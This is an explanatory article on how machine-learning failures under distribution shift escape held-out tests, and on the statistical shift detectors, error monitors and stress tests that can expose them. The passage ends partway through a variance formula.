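# Evaluations that make machine-learning failures visible under distribution shift

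## What distribution shift is and why failures under it go unnoticed

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers usually judge a model with a held-out test, in which they set aside some of the examples at random before training and later count how many of those the model gets right. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it later meets. It can occur when a hospital replaces its scanners, a retailer opens in another country, or a traffic camera's lens wears. The held-out examples all came from the old source, so the test score does not change. Meanwhile, the model keeps producing answers in the usual format, often with the usual confidence, even when many of them are wrong. Evaluation under distribution shift aims to reveal such failures before they do damage.

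### What a held-out test guarantees

Write P for the distribution behind the training data, meaning the probability with which the source produces each pair of an input x and its correct label y. For a classifier f, the quantity of interest is

err(P) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y when the pair (x, y) comes from P.

Nobody can observe err(P) directly, because that would take every example the source could ever produce. The held-out test estimates it from n examples. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) works out how good the estimate is. Its standard deviation is at most √(0.25/n), so 10,000 test examples put the measured error within one percentage point of err(P) with about 95% confidence. That calculation relies on an approximation for large samples. An inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963 holds at any sample size, and Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, states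 it in a convenient form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

err(P) ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.012. If a classifier misclassifies 5% of the test examples, we can therefore be 95% confident that its true error is at most about 6.2%.

This guarantee holds however complicated the model is, but it has three conditions. The classifier must be fixed before anyone looks at the test examples. If a team scores twenty classifiers on the same examples, and each score has a 5% chance of being misleading, the team should expect one misleading score. The test examples must also be independent of one another and all come from P.

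Distribution shift breaks the last condition. Let Q be the distribution of data the model is used on, and err(Q) the model's error on Q. Hoeffding's inequality has no term for Q, so enlarging the test from 10,000 examples to ten million would estimate err(P) almost exactly but would not reduce the uncertainty about err(Q).

### Three kinds of shift

A distribution over inputs and labels can be written as the probability of the input times the probability of the label given that input, or as the probability of the label times the probability of the input given that label. Shifts are usually named for the factor that changes. The everyday examples below come from Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*.

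| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(x) | P(y given x) | A cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs meets cartoons |
| Label shift | The label proportions, P(y) | P(x given y) | A disease becomes more common, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | The relation between input and label, P(y given x) | Often P(x) | The everyday name for a soft drink differs from one US region to the next |

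*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds sub-population shift, in which the same groups appear in new proportions. Real cases usually mix several types of shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had few samples from healthy men of that age, so it collected healthy samples from university students. A model could easily have told the patients from the students, who differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease, so it would have scored very well on a held-out test from the same samples.

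*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that concept shift is the hardest of the three to deal with because the change happens outside the data the model learned from. In an extreme case, the inputs stay the same and every label flips, so that all "cats" are now "dogs". Inspecting the inputs could not reveal this change, so detecting it would require fresh labels.

### A classifier that scores 95% and is right half the time

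Suppose a classifier has to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds, with equal numbers of each. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. Training happens to produce a classifier that ignores the bird. It labels a photograph "waterbird" if the background is water and "landbird" if the background is land, always with a confidence of 0.95. The background is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

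On the held-out test, the classifier correctly labels every photograph whose background matches its bird and mislabels the rest, so its accuracy is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 95%. With 10,000 test photographs, the margin of error is under half a percentage point, so 95% is a precise estimate of the classifier's accuracy under P.

Suppose the classifier is then used where the background matches the bird only half the time. Its accuracy falls to 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0 = 50%, no better than a coin toss. Its confidence stays at 0.95 because it depends only on the background, which every photograph still has. "Waterbird" also remains half of all answers, because half the photographs showed water in training (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) and half show water now (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). An operator watching average confidence and the mix of answers would see no change, even though the error rate had risen from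 5% to 50%.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, Waterbirds, by combining bird photographs with new backgrounds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images and half of the test images. A standard image network, ResNet-50, had an average accuracy of 97.3% when the test had the same mix as the training data, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. So, unlike the imaginary network, it learned something about birds, but it relied on the background enough to fail on 40% of the photographs in that group. *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes similar shortcuts in models that answer questions about pictures, some of which map a single keyword to a likely answer.

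Real networks usually do become less confident under shift, but their confidence falls by less than their accuracy. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained classifiers on broad categories such as "dog", then tested them on subtypes absent from training, such as new kinds of dog or fungus. In their largest experiment, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7% while its average confidence fell from 93.4% to 82.3%, so its overconfidence grew from about 2 points to about 22. A network's confidence drops much more for images that look damaged than for clean images of something new. When they degraded the familiar images, with noise or blur for example, until accuracy had fallen by the same amount, confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points over four datasets, compared with 9.9 for the unfamiliar subtypes.

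Su and colleagues also checked whether confidence could still separate right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, a common measure in this field. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with a tie counting as half. If three positives score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.3, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Here the positives are correct answers and the score is confidence. The imaginary bird classifier has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because all its answers tie at 0.95, so its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to double-check. Su and colleagues found that AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on most of the datasets and by 0.05 on one of species photographs. Because AUROC depends only on the order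 of the scores, lowering all the confidences without changing their order would fix the average overconfidence but not the drop in AUROC.

### Silent and loud failure

Well-designed software gives a warning when it receives unexpected input, but machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently", as *Failing Loudly* puts it. A failure is silent when every monitored measurement still looks normal. A loud failure causes an alarm, a failed check or a visibly bad score before harm reveals it.

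Whether a failure is silent or loud depends on what people monitor. The bird classifier fails silently if its operators track only average confidence. If they also label 200 incoming photographs by hand each week, the same failure is loud within days, because they will find that the classifier got about 100 of them wrong when they expected 10.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives a formal version. Let M be the set of measurements in operation, and suppose each has a record of the values it takes while the system is healthy. For a system in state s, define δ(s, M) = 1 if at least one measurement falls outside its healthy values, and 0 otherwise. A system that is failing while δ(s, M) = 0 shows "evaluation blindness". Now let M* be the set of all measurements that somebody could compute from the available signals. If δ(s, M*) = 1, the blindness is incidental, because a monitor would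 have caught the failure but nobody installed it. Bajaj's example of such a monitor is a simple pattern search for personal data in a system's outputs. If δ(s, M*) = 0, the blindness is structural, and more monitoring of the existing signals will not help. The operators need a new kind of evidence, such as human judgments that they have not been collecting. The flipped cats and dogs are a structural case until new labels arrive.

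The boundary is less sharp than the notation suggests, because someone has to decide which signals count as available. Bajaj calls a bug in TRL, an open-source library for training language models, structural because only a comparison with an outside specification exposed it. But Bajaj also lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to detect the bug, and the training run was already computing ratios of that kind.

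Bajaj assembled 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems and the press, and classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert fired and the problem was found through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. But Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second engineer independently labelled 20 of the 36, but only for the type of failure. Five of the 19 were failures of the evaluation system itself, a type that is silent by definition; without that type, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Even a random sample of 36 would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way, and this sample is far from random. It over-represents incidents bad enough to reach a court or a newspaper, and it cannot include failures that nobody has yet discovered. It also extends beyond distribution shift and even beyond machine learning, since Bajaj counts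 Horizon, the UK Post Office accounting system behind more than 700 wrongful prosecutions. The count is decent evidence that silent failures are not rare among documented incidents, but it is not an estimate of how often deployed models fail silently.

### Why silence is dangerous

The most direct way to tell that a model is failing is to compare its answers with correct labels, but once a model is in use, those labels tend to arrive late. A lender, for example, learns whether a borrower defaults months after approving the loan. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that operators commonly watch for changes in the incoming data instead, and that finding a change does not tell them how it has affected the model. This limit applies to statistical tests for shift in general.

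When labels arrive late, errors accumulate before anyone can detect them. If the bird classifier handled 1,000 photographs a day and the first labels took 30 days to arrive, it would have made 15,000 mistakes by then, while its operators would have expected 1,500. When a model makes decisions about people, those decisions can also change the data. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts basing decisions on footwear, applicants buy Oxfords, and footwear no longer predicts repayment.

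The form of the output also gives little warning. In 2023 a New York attorney filed a brief with realistic-looking citations to six cases that did not exist, which ChatGPT had generated. In many vision systems, nobody checks the confident predictions. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe deployed classifiers that accept these predictions automatically and hold back only the uncertain ones, so a confident error passes through. In the experiments of *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), holding back uncertain cases became less effective at separating easy inputs from hard ones as the shift grew.

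Human review is an unreliable way to notice that a model has started to fail, because a wrong answer can sway the reviewer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters simulated the AI and chose its error rate, so the percentages do not carry over to any hospital. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports an effect in the same direction in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, whose diagnoses were less accurate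 with incorrect AI advice than with no advice.

### Where an evaluation harness loses a failure

An evaluation harness is the software and procedure used to test a model. It consists of a set of test items, code that presents them to the model, a rule for scoring the outputs, a way of combining the scores, a threshold for acceptable results, and a way to report bad results to someone who can act on them. A failure can be missed at any of these points.

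Perhaps most often, a failure under shift goes unnoticed because no test item triggers it. If all the items come from P, the harness measures only err(P), however well the rest of it works. Bajaj lists this gap between test queries and real ones as a separate type of failure, alongside contamination, where test items have leaked into the training data and a high score may reflect memory. Stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check one stated requirement, can add the missing cases. Even when the items would expose a failure, faults in the harness's code can hide it.

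The scoring rule may measure the wrong thing. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five checks while the variety of its outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5. An evaluation that scored only accuracy would have missed this loss of variety.

Averaging hides failures that are already in the results file. The bird classifier's held-out test contains 10,000 photographs, including about 500 in which the background does not match the bird, and the classifier gets every one of those wrong. Scoring them separately would reveal 0% accuracy before release. In the overall score, they lower accuracy by about five percentage points, which looks like ordinary error.

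After that, the problems are organisational. A score can't trigger an alert unless someone has set a threshold for it. Bajaj describes a case, combined from several companies, in which a model's answers grew steadily longer and no alert existed for length. The team found out three weeks later from a backlog of support tickets. Bajaj also lists alerts that fire correctly but go to the wrong team as an operational failure.

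## Testing incoming data for shift before trusting a model's output

Correct labels tend to arrive late, but inputs are available at once, so operators can check whether new inputs still resemble the old ones before acting on the model's output. *Failing Loudly* (Stephan Rabanser, Stephan Günnemann and Zachary Lipton, NeurIPS 2019) compares methods for doing this. All of them rely on a two-sample test, which needs no labels and measures how unlikely the difference between two sets of observations would be if both came from the same distribution.

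### From a batch of images to an alarm

Two-sample tests get worse at detecting differences as the inputs get larger, and a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. The method therefore starts by reducing each input to a few numbers, which the deployed model itself can do. For example, a classifier with ten classes turns each image into ten probabilities, so the operators run it on a set of old images and a batch of new ones and keep only the probabilities.

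In 2018, Lipton and others proposed detecting label shift, in which only the class proportions change, by comparing how often a classifier gives each answer on the original and incoming data. Let C be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the fraction of class j inputs that the classifier labels i. Under label shift, C stays the same, and the answer frequencies equal C times the class proportions. If C is invertible, different class proportions always produce different answer frequencies, so comparing those frequencies is enough to detect the shift. The argument does not cover other kinds of shift.

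Next, the operators compare the old and new values of each output, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

Z = the largest value, over all z, of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

F_old(z) is the share of old values at or below z, and F_new(z) is the same share for the new values. Suppose the probability for "cat" is at most 0.2 on 85% of the old images but on only 60% of the new ones, and the two shares differ by less at every other value. Then Z = 0.25. The test converts Z into a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed. With 100 old and 100 new images, a gap of 0.25 has a p-value of about 0.004.

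Ten outputs give ten p-values, and any of them can be low by chance. If the tests were independent and the operators raised an alarm whenever any p-value fell below 0.05, they would raise a false alarm on 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of batches without a shift. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/10 = 0.005 per output. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 10 × 0.005 = 5%, even if the tests depend on one another, as they do here because the ten probabilities must add up to 1.

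The operators raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below 0.005, so the "cat" output would trigger one. The 5% limit applies to each batch separately, so a team that tested a new batch every day could expect up to 18 false alarms a year.

### Which shifts the test detected

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton ran their main experiments on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They altered the test images in ten ways. Some alterations used random noise or combinations of rotation, displacement and zoom, each at three strengths. Others included tiny changes calculated to fool the classifier and the removal of images of one class. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. For batches of 10 to 10,000 images, they recorded how often each method reported a shift, averaged over five random splits of the data.

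| What the test compared | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's ten probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Only the predicted class | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Accuracy of a second classifier trained to tell old images from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier's own probabilities worked best at almost every batch size. A team that already runs a classifier can therefore add the test without training anything. Keeping only the predicted class discards changes in confidence, and at 100 images this cut the detection rate by more than half. A kernel test compares all the numbers jointly and needs no correction for multiple tests. Its best version detected 43% of shifts at 100 images and 61% at 1,000.

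These averages conceal large differences between shifts. When the new batch contained only zeros, some of them also rotated, displaced and zoomed, the test on the probabilities detected the shift in every run with 20 or more images. Even with 10,000 images, it detected the faintest noise in only 10% of runs. That is 3 of the 30 runs (two datasets, three fractions of affected images and five splits), hardly more than the expected number of false alarms. For medium noise, the rate reached 37%. When images of one class were removed, the test detected the shift in 7% of runs with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. With 100 images, the detection rate was 64% when the shift affected every image and 25% when it affected a tenth of them.

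The test needs large batches to detect small shifts. At the threshold of 0.005, it flags a shift between two sets of 100 images only when the gap reaches about 0.245, whereas for two sets of 10,000 a gap of 0.025 is enough. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) evaluates two current monitoring tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on a switch from one collection of overhead images to another. Detection with these tools also generally improved with more images per test. One exception was the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the two curves instead of taking the largest, and which did well even with the smallest batches.

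If the reduction step discards what changed, a larger batch won't help detect the shift. This happens with the imaginary bird classifier, where the shift leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, so Z stays at zero. A reduction that recorded the bird as well as the background could catch the change. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct but suspect that they are very rare unless someone is attacking the system. Completely undetectable shifts probably are rare, but the outputs of a model that relies on a shortcut are still a poor way to detect that the shortcut has stopped working.

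### When an alarm does not mean a failure

COIL-100 is a set of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. One experiment used views between 0° and 175° as the old data and views between 180° and 355° as the new data. The test correctly detected a shift, since the back of an object looks different from its front, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. When the angles were shuffled so that both sets contained all of them, the test no longer detected a shift.

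Shift detection found a difference even between the standard MNIST training and test sets, which researchers treat as samples from one source. Many of the most unusual test images showed the digit 6. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ (about 0.05 divided by the 784 pixels). The difference is real but harmless to a digit classifier. A tiny p-value is strong evidence that two sets differ, but in a large sample the difference may be trivial.

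One proposed way to find out whether a shift does harm is to label a few of the new examples, chosen with a domain classifier. This second classifier is trained on half of the old and half of the new images to tell which set an image came from. If it does significantly better than guessing on the remaining halves, the two sets differ. People then label the new images that it most confidently identifies as new, and the operators compare the deployed model's accuracy on them with its usual accuracy. In the experiments, this separated harmful shifts from harmless ones with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were images, or 10 to 100 labels for a batch of 10,000.

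The result is more useful as a warning than as an estimate of accuracy, because the labelled images are deliberately untypical. Suppose a tenth of the new images have damage and the model misclassifies half of those. If the top-ranked images are all damaged, the check would measure 50% accuracy, although overall accuracy has fallen by only about five points. The ranking can also miss images on which the model fails. A new scanner might add a harmless border to every image, and the domain classifier could rank the images by that border while the model fails on an unfamiliar disease visible in a few of them.

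An alarm also doesn't show what caused the shift. The population may have changed, or a fault in the software that prepares the data may have corrupted a column. Leest and colleagues reproduce both kinds of change on older data with known labels, then use the altered data to estimate the model's performance and how much a repair would improve it. In their experiments with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved both estimates.

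### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Two hospitals could receive identical streams of scans. In the first, the relation between scan and diagnosis is the same as in training, but in the second, a new disease has appeared that looks like an old one, so many of the diagnoses should be different. A monitor that uses only the scans, or anything computed from them, such as the model's outputs, receives the same data in both hospitals, so it raises alarms equally often. If its false-alarm rate in the first hospital is 5%, its detection rate in the second is also 5%.

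Under concept shift, the correct labels can change while the inputs stay the same, as when the labels for cats and dogs are swapped. No statistic computed from the inputs alone can detect this. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives the general argument that any unsupervised monitoring statistic is a function T(X) of the inputs, so if the distribution of X stays the same, the distribution of T(X) does too. Even when the inputs do change, unlabelled data alone cannot show whether the change is harmful. Images from a new scanner, for example, may be unlike any that people have labelled, and their correct labels could be anything. Monitoring without labels therefore requires an assumption about how the observable data relate to the model's errors.

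Labels remove this obstacle. For medical software, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing for a change in label proportions first and, if there is none, running a two-sample test on inputs and labels together. With enough labelled cases, a team can also compare the inputs within each outcome class, which would differ under concept shift but not under label shift. But as with COIL-100, an alarm from such a test does not necessarily mean the model has become less accurate, because the relation between inputs and labels can change without affecting accuracy.

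### Monitoring the error rate with labels

A more direct approach is to test for a rise in the error rate and ignore every other change. Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced a monitor of this kind in 2022, and Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, explain how it works. Before deployment, the operators compute an upper bound U on the model's error on the old data. As labels arrive, they keep updating a lower bound L on its average error since deployment. They raise an alarm when

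L > U + ε,

where ε is the increase they are willing to tolerate.

The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the operators can check it after every observation without accumulating false alarms. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, whereas the daily two-sample test could produce 18 false alarms in one year. The guarantee requires no assumption about the type of shift, but the operators need a correct label for every observation as soon as the model has made its prediction.

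Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed. A second model, such as a language model, supplies synthetic labels for most of the new inputs, and people label a small random sample. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error = (error by synthetic labels on the unlabelled inputs) + (true error − error by synthetic labels, both on the labelled inputs).

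Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 4% of 1,000 new inputs, judged by the synthetic labels. On another 50 inputs, it is wrong 20% of the time by the human labels and 6% by the synthetic ones. The synthetic labels understate the error rate by 14 points, so the corrected estimate is 4 + 14 = 18%. On average, this correction cancels any bias in the synthetic labels. A poor labelling model makes the estimate noisier and delays the alarm, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds, in the same form as for full labelling. The guarantee does require the human-labelled inputs to be a random sample of the current data in each round, so it fails if people label only the easy cases. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to image classification, a telecommunications task and language-model outputs graded by another language model. They report more accurate and timely detection than existing monitors,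 with or without labels.

Both monitors track the average error since deployment, so they react slowly after a long period of low error. If a model with an error of 5% and a tolerance of 5 points jumps to 50% error after 100 rounds, the average passes 10% in the 13th bad round. If the jump comes after 1,000 rounds, the average passes 10% only in the 126th. Allowing for statistical uncertainty would lengthen both delays. A team could restart the average periodically, but each restart would need its own share of the false-alarm budget.

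### Monitors that do without labels

Amoukou and colleagues extended the 2022 monitor to settings with no new labels. They train a second model to predict the first model's error from the input. These predictions were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in error on the tabular datasets, so the method only checks whether each one exceeds a threshold. They choose a threshold that mostly separates large errors from small ones on old labelled data, then track the share of new inputs whose predicted error exceeds it.

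The false-alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that inputs the second model flags despite their small true error do not become more common than they were in the old data. A shift towards inputs that look difficult but that the deployed model handles well would violate this assumption. The assumption may not always hold exactly, but violations were small in the realistic settings tested.

In tests on thousands of simulated shifts across four tabular datasets, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Another test used natural shifts in US census data. For each state, a model trained on 2014 data predicted whether people in the other states and in later years earned more than $50,000. The monitor detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, though just 1.9% of its alarms were false. On data like these, an alarm is strong evidence of a harmful shift, but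 the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

Another family of monitors uses disagreement between models, on the idea that models which all fit the training data will give similar answers on familiar inputs but diverge on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) built one such monitor, D3M, in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. They train the network's last layer as a probability distribution and draw many slightly different versions of the model from it. For each batch, they record the highest rate at which any version contradicts the main prediction. They first do this repeatedly on familiar data, then raise an alarm if the rate on a new batch is higher than, say, 90% of the rates on familiar data.

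On images of lymph-node tissue from a hospital outside the training data, D3M raised an alarm in 89% of trials with ten images. The test on classifier outputs that had performed best in *Failing Loudly* raised one in 16%. With 50 images from a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, the rates were 74% and 12%. D3M's results varied widely on a heart-disease dataset, where its detection rate with 50 patients averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. Detectron, an older disagreement monitor, had a higher detection rate than D3M in six of the nine comparisons, but it retrains models for each check and needs the original training data.

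D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other monitors on a harmless shift. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to later half-years, where its performance barely fell. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients of other ages, performance dropped clearly, and all the monitors detected the drop.

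An idealised version of D3M provably keeps false alarms close to the chosen rate even when the inputs shift harmlessly. The proof that it detects harmful shifts assumes that the correct label for a given input has not changed and that disagreement rises along with the errors. If disagreement does not rise, the detection rate can drop to roughly the false-alarm rate. This could happen when the model relies on a shortcut. D3M varies only the last layer, so all its versions use the same features, and if those features describe the background and not the bird, the versions will agree on the wrong answer.

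*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to prior-fitted networks, which take a whole table of labelled examples as input and make predictions for new rows without retraining. Its monitor, CALD, briefly adjusts the output part of the network to answer correctly on a small labelled "anchor" set of familiar rows while contradicting the network's earlier answers on the new batch. These goals conflict if the new rows resemble the anchor rows, and the error measure on the anchor set stays high. If the new rows are very different, the network can satisfy both goals and that measure falls, so an unusually low value triggers the alarm.

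With K practice runs on familiar data and a chosen level α, CALD's false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1). For α = 0.05 and K = 99, that is 6%. This bound applies only to batches with no shift, so the evidence that CALD resists harmless shifts is experimental. Over 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other monitors on harmful shifts and had the best balance on harmless ones. However, the learning rate for that comparison was chosen using examples of known shifts, so the bound does not cover those results. The proof that harmful shift lowers the anchor measure applies only to extreme shifts, and none of the ten benchmarks checked met its condition.

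All these monitors treat the model as fine until the evidence shows otherwise. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite hypothesis, that accuracy is lower on the new data than on the old test data by more than a margin m. Its test returns "suitable" if it can reject this hypothesis and "inconclusive" otherwise, so a small batch tends to produce an "inconclusive" result where the other monitors would raise no alarm. To estimate accuracy without labels, the method computes twelve signals from the model's outputs, such as its highest probability, and uses old labelled data to fit a formula that turns the signals into a probability that the answer is correct. It then compares the average of these probabilities on the old and new data.

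On satellite photographs of land use, accuracy fell by more than 3 points in 8,400 of almost 29,000 experiments, and with m = 0 the filter never returned "suitable" in any of those 8,400. It made a few mistakes on smaller drops. The number of experiments overstates the evidence, because the experiments reuse the same 46 sets of photographs and three trained models in different combinations.

The chance of a wrong "suitable" is at most the chosen level, usually 5%, if the estimated probabilities are accurate on average for both the old and the new data. Without that assumption there is no guarantee, and under an unknown shift nobody can verify it from unlabelled data. Pouget and colleagues therefore suggest that the model's owner periodically label a small sample from a user and replace m with

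m′ = m + (overestimate of accuracy on old data) − (overestimate on new data).

If the formula overestimates accuracy by 1 point on the old data and 8 points on the new, the correction changes a margin of 3 points to 3 + 1 − 8 = −4. The filter can then return "suitable" only if the estimated accuracy is at least 4 points higher on the new data than on the old. The experiments did not include this correction because the labelled sample it requires may be unavailable or may not represent the data the model will receive.

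## Fifty image classifiers with equal test scores and unequal stress-test scores

D3M and similar monitors rely on the fact that models which fit the same training data can disagree about unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much such models can differ. They trained one image classifier fifty times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values. The fifty networks had almost the same accuracy on the held-out test, but some were much more accurate than others on pixelated copies of the same photographs.

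### Underspecification and shortcuts

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same held-out score. This is harmless if the models also behave alike on other data. But if their err(P) is equal and their err(Q) differs, the developer cannot use the held-out test to choose between them, and an arbitrary detail such as the seed determines which one the developer gets.

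Even models with only two parameters can fit the same data and make different predictions. In a standard model of epidemics, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they remain infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A disease with β = 1.2 and D = 1 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.25 and D = 20. Both fit the early data, but at the peak the one-day disease infects 1.5% of the population at once and the twenty-day disease infects 48%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

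Some shortcuts cause failures that every retrained model would share. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks record a medical judgement that may rest on information missing from the photograph, so a model has to use them to get the best possible held-out score. Retrained models could differ, however, if the background in the imaginary bird example had matched the bird in all the training photographs instead of 95% of them. A model that used only the bird would then score 100% on the held-out test, as would a model that used only the background, so different training runs could learn different rules.

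The two problems need different fixes. A model that ignores the ink gets a lower held-out score, because the ink is informative there. An underspecified procedure can take on an extra requirement with little or no loss in held-out score. For example, D'Amour and colleagues found that a model predicting acute kidney injury from hospital records relied on the time of day. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time did equally well on the held-out test.

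### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues use stratified, shifted and contrastive stress tests.

A stratified test divides ordinary test data into slices and compares a model's scores across them. For example, a model that diagnoses skin conditions might be required to be similarly accurate on each skin type.

A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. ImageNet-C adds artificial damage, such as pixelation or snow, to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes. ObjectNet contains new, crowdsourced photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

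A contrastive test compares a model's outputs on matched inputs, so it can reveal a fault that would be missed in an average. For example, if a model rates how similar two sentences are, a tester can measure the similarity of "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and subtract its similarity to "a man is walking". The difference should be about zero if the model does not associate doctors with a gender.

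### Results for the fifty networks

D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model with different seeds, confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal, and run the stress tests on every copy. They then check how much the stress-test scores vary, whether the held-out scores predict them, and whether the differences are systematic or could be due to chance.

They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet fifty times. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet thirty times, varying the seed and the method of choosing starting values. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in percentage points. The damaged images are from ImageNet-C at its highest intensity.

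| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.11 | 86.2% ± 0.09 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of the scores was about 22 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of fifty networks would typically differ by half a point on ordinary images and by 11 points on pixelated ones. Chance cannot explain the 11-point gap, because if every network had the same 19.7% chance of being right on each of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, the standard deviation would be only about 0.18 points.

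The held-out scores did little to help identify which networks would do well on damaged images. Every 95% confidence interval for the correlation between ordinary and ImageNet-C accuracy included zero. For ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT, where 1 would mean the same order on both tests. These figures compare copies of one model; across models of very different quality, the two kinds of score tend to rise together. The correlation was also weak among much simpler models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different selection from nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The rank correlation between the models' errors on British participants and on other participants was 0.135.

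Yet most of the damage from pixelation was common to all fifty networks. Average accuracy fell by 56 points, and the best network would probably score only about 5 points above the average, so choosing a lucky seed would not make ResNet-50 usable on such images. The shared loss could come from the data or from a preference built into the training procedure, and changing the seed cannot show which. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call their method conservative, meaning that a wide spread in scores is evidence of underspecification but a narrow spread does not rule it out.

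Small differences between held-out scores may not be real at all. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated differences in quality from luck on a particular set of test images. Let pᵢ be the share of networks that misclassify image i. If mistakes on different images are independent, luck alone gives the error rate a variance of

(1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

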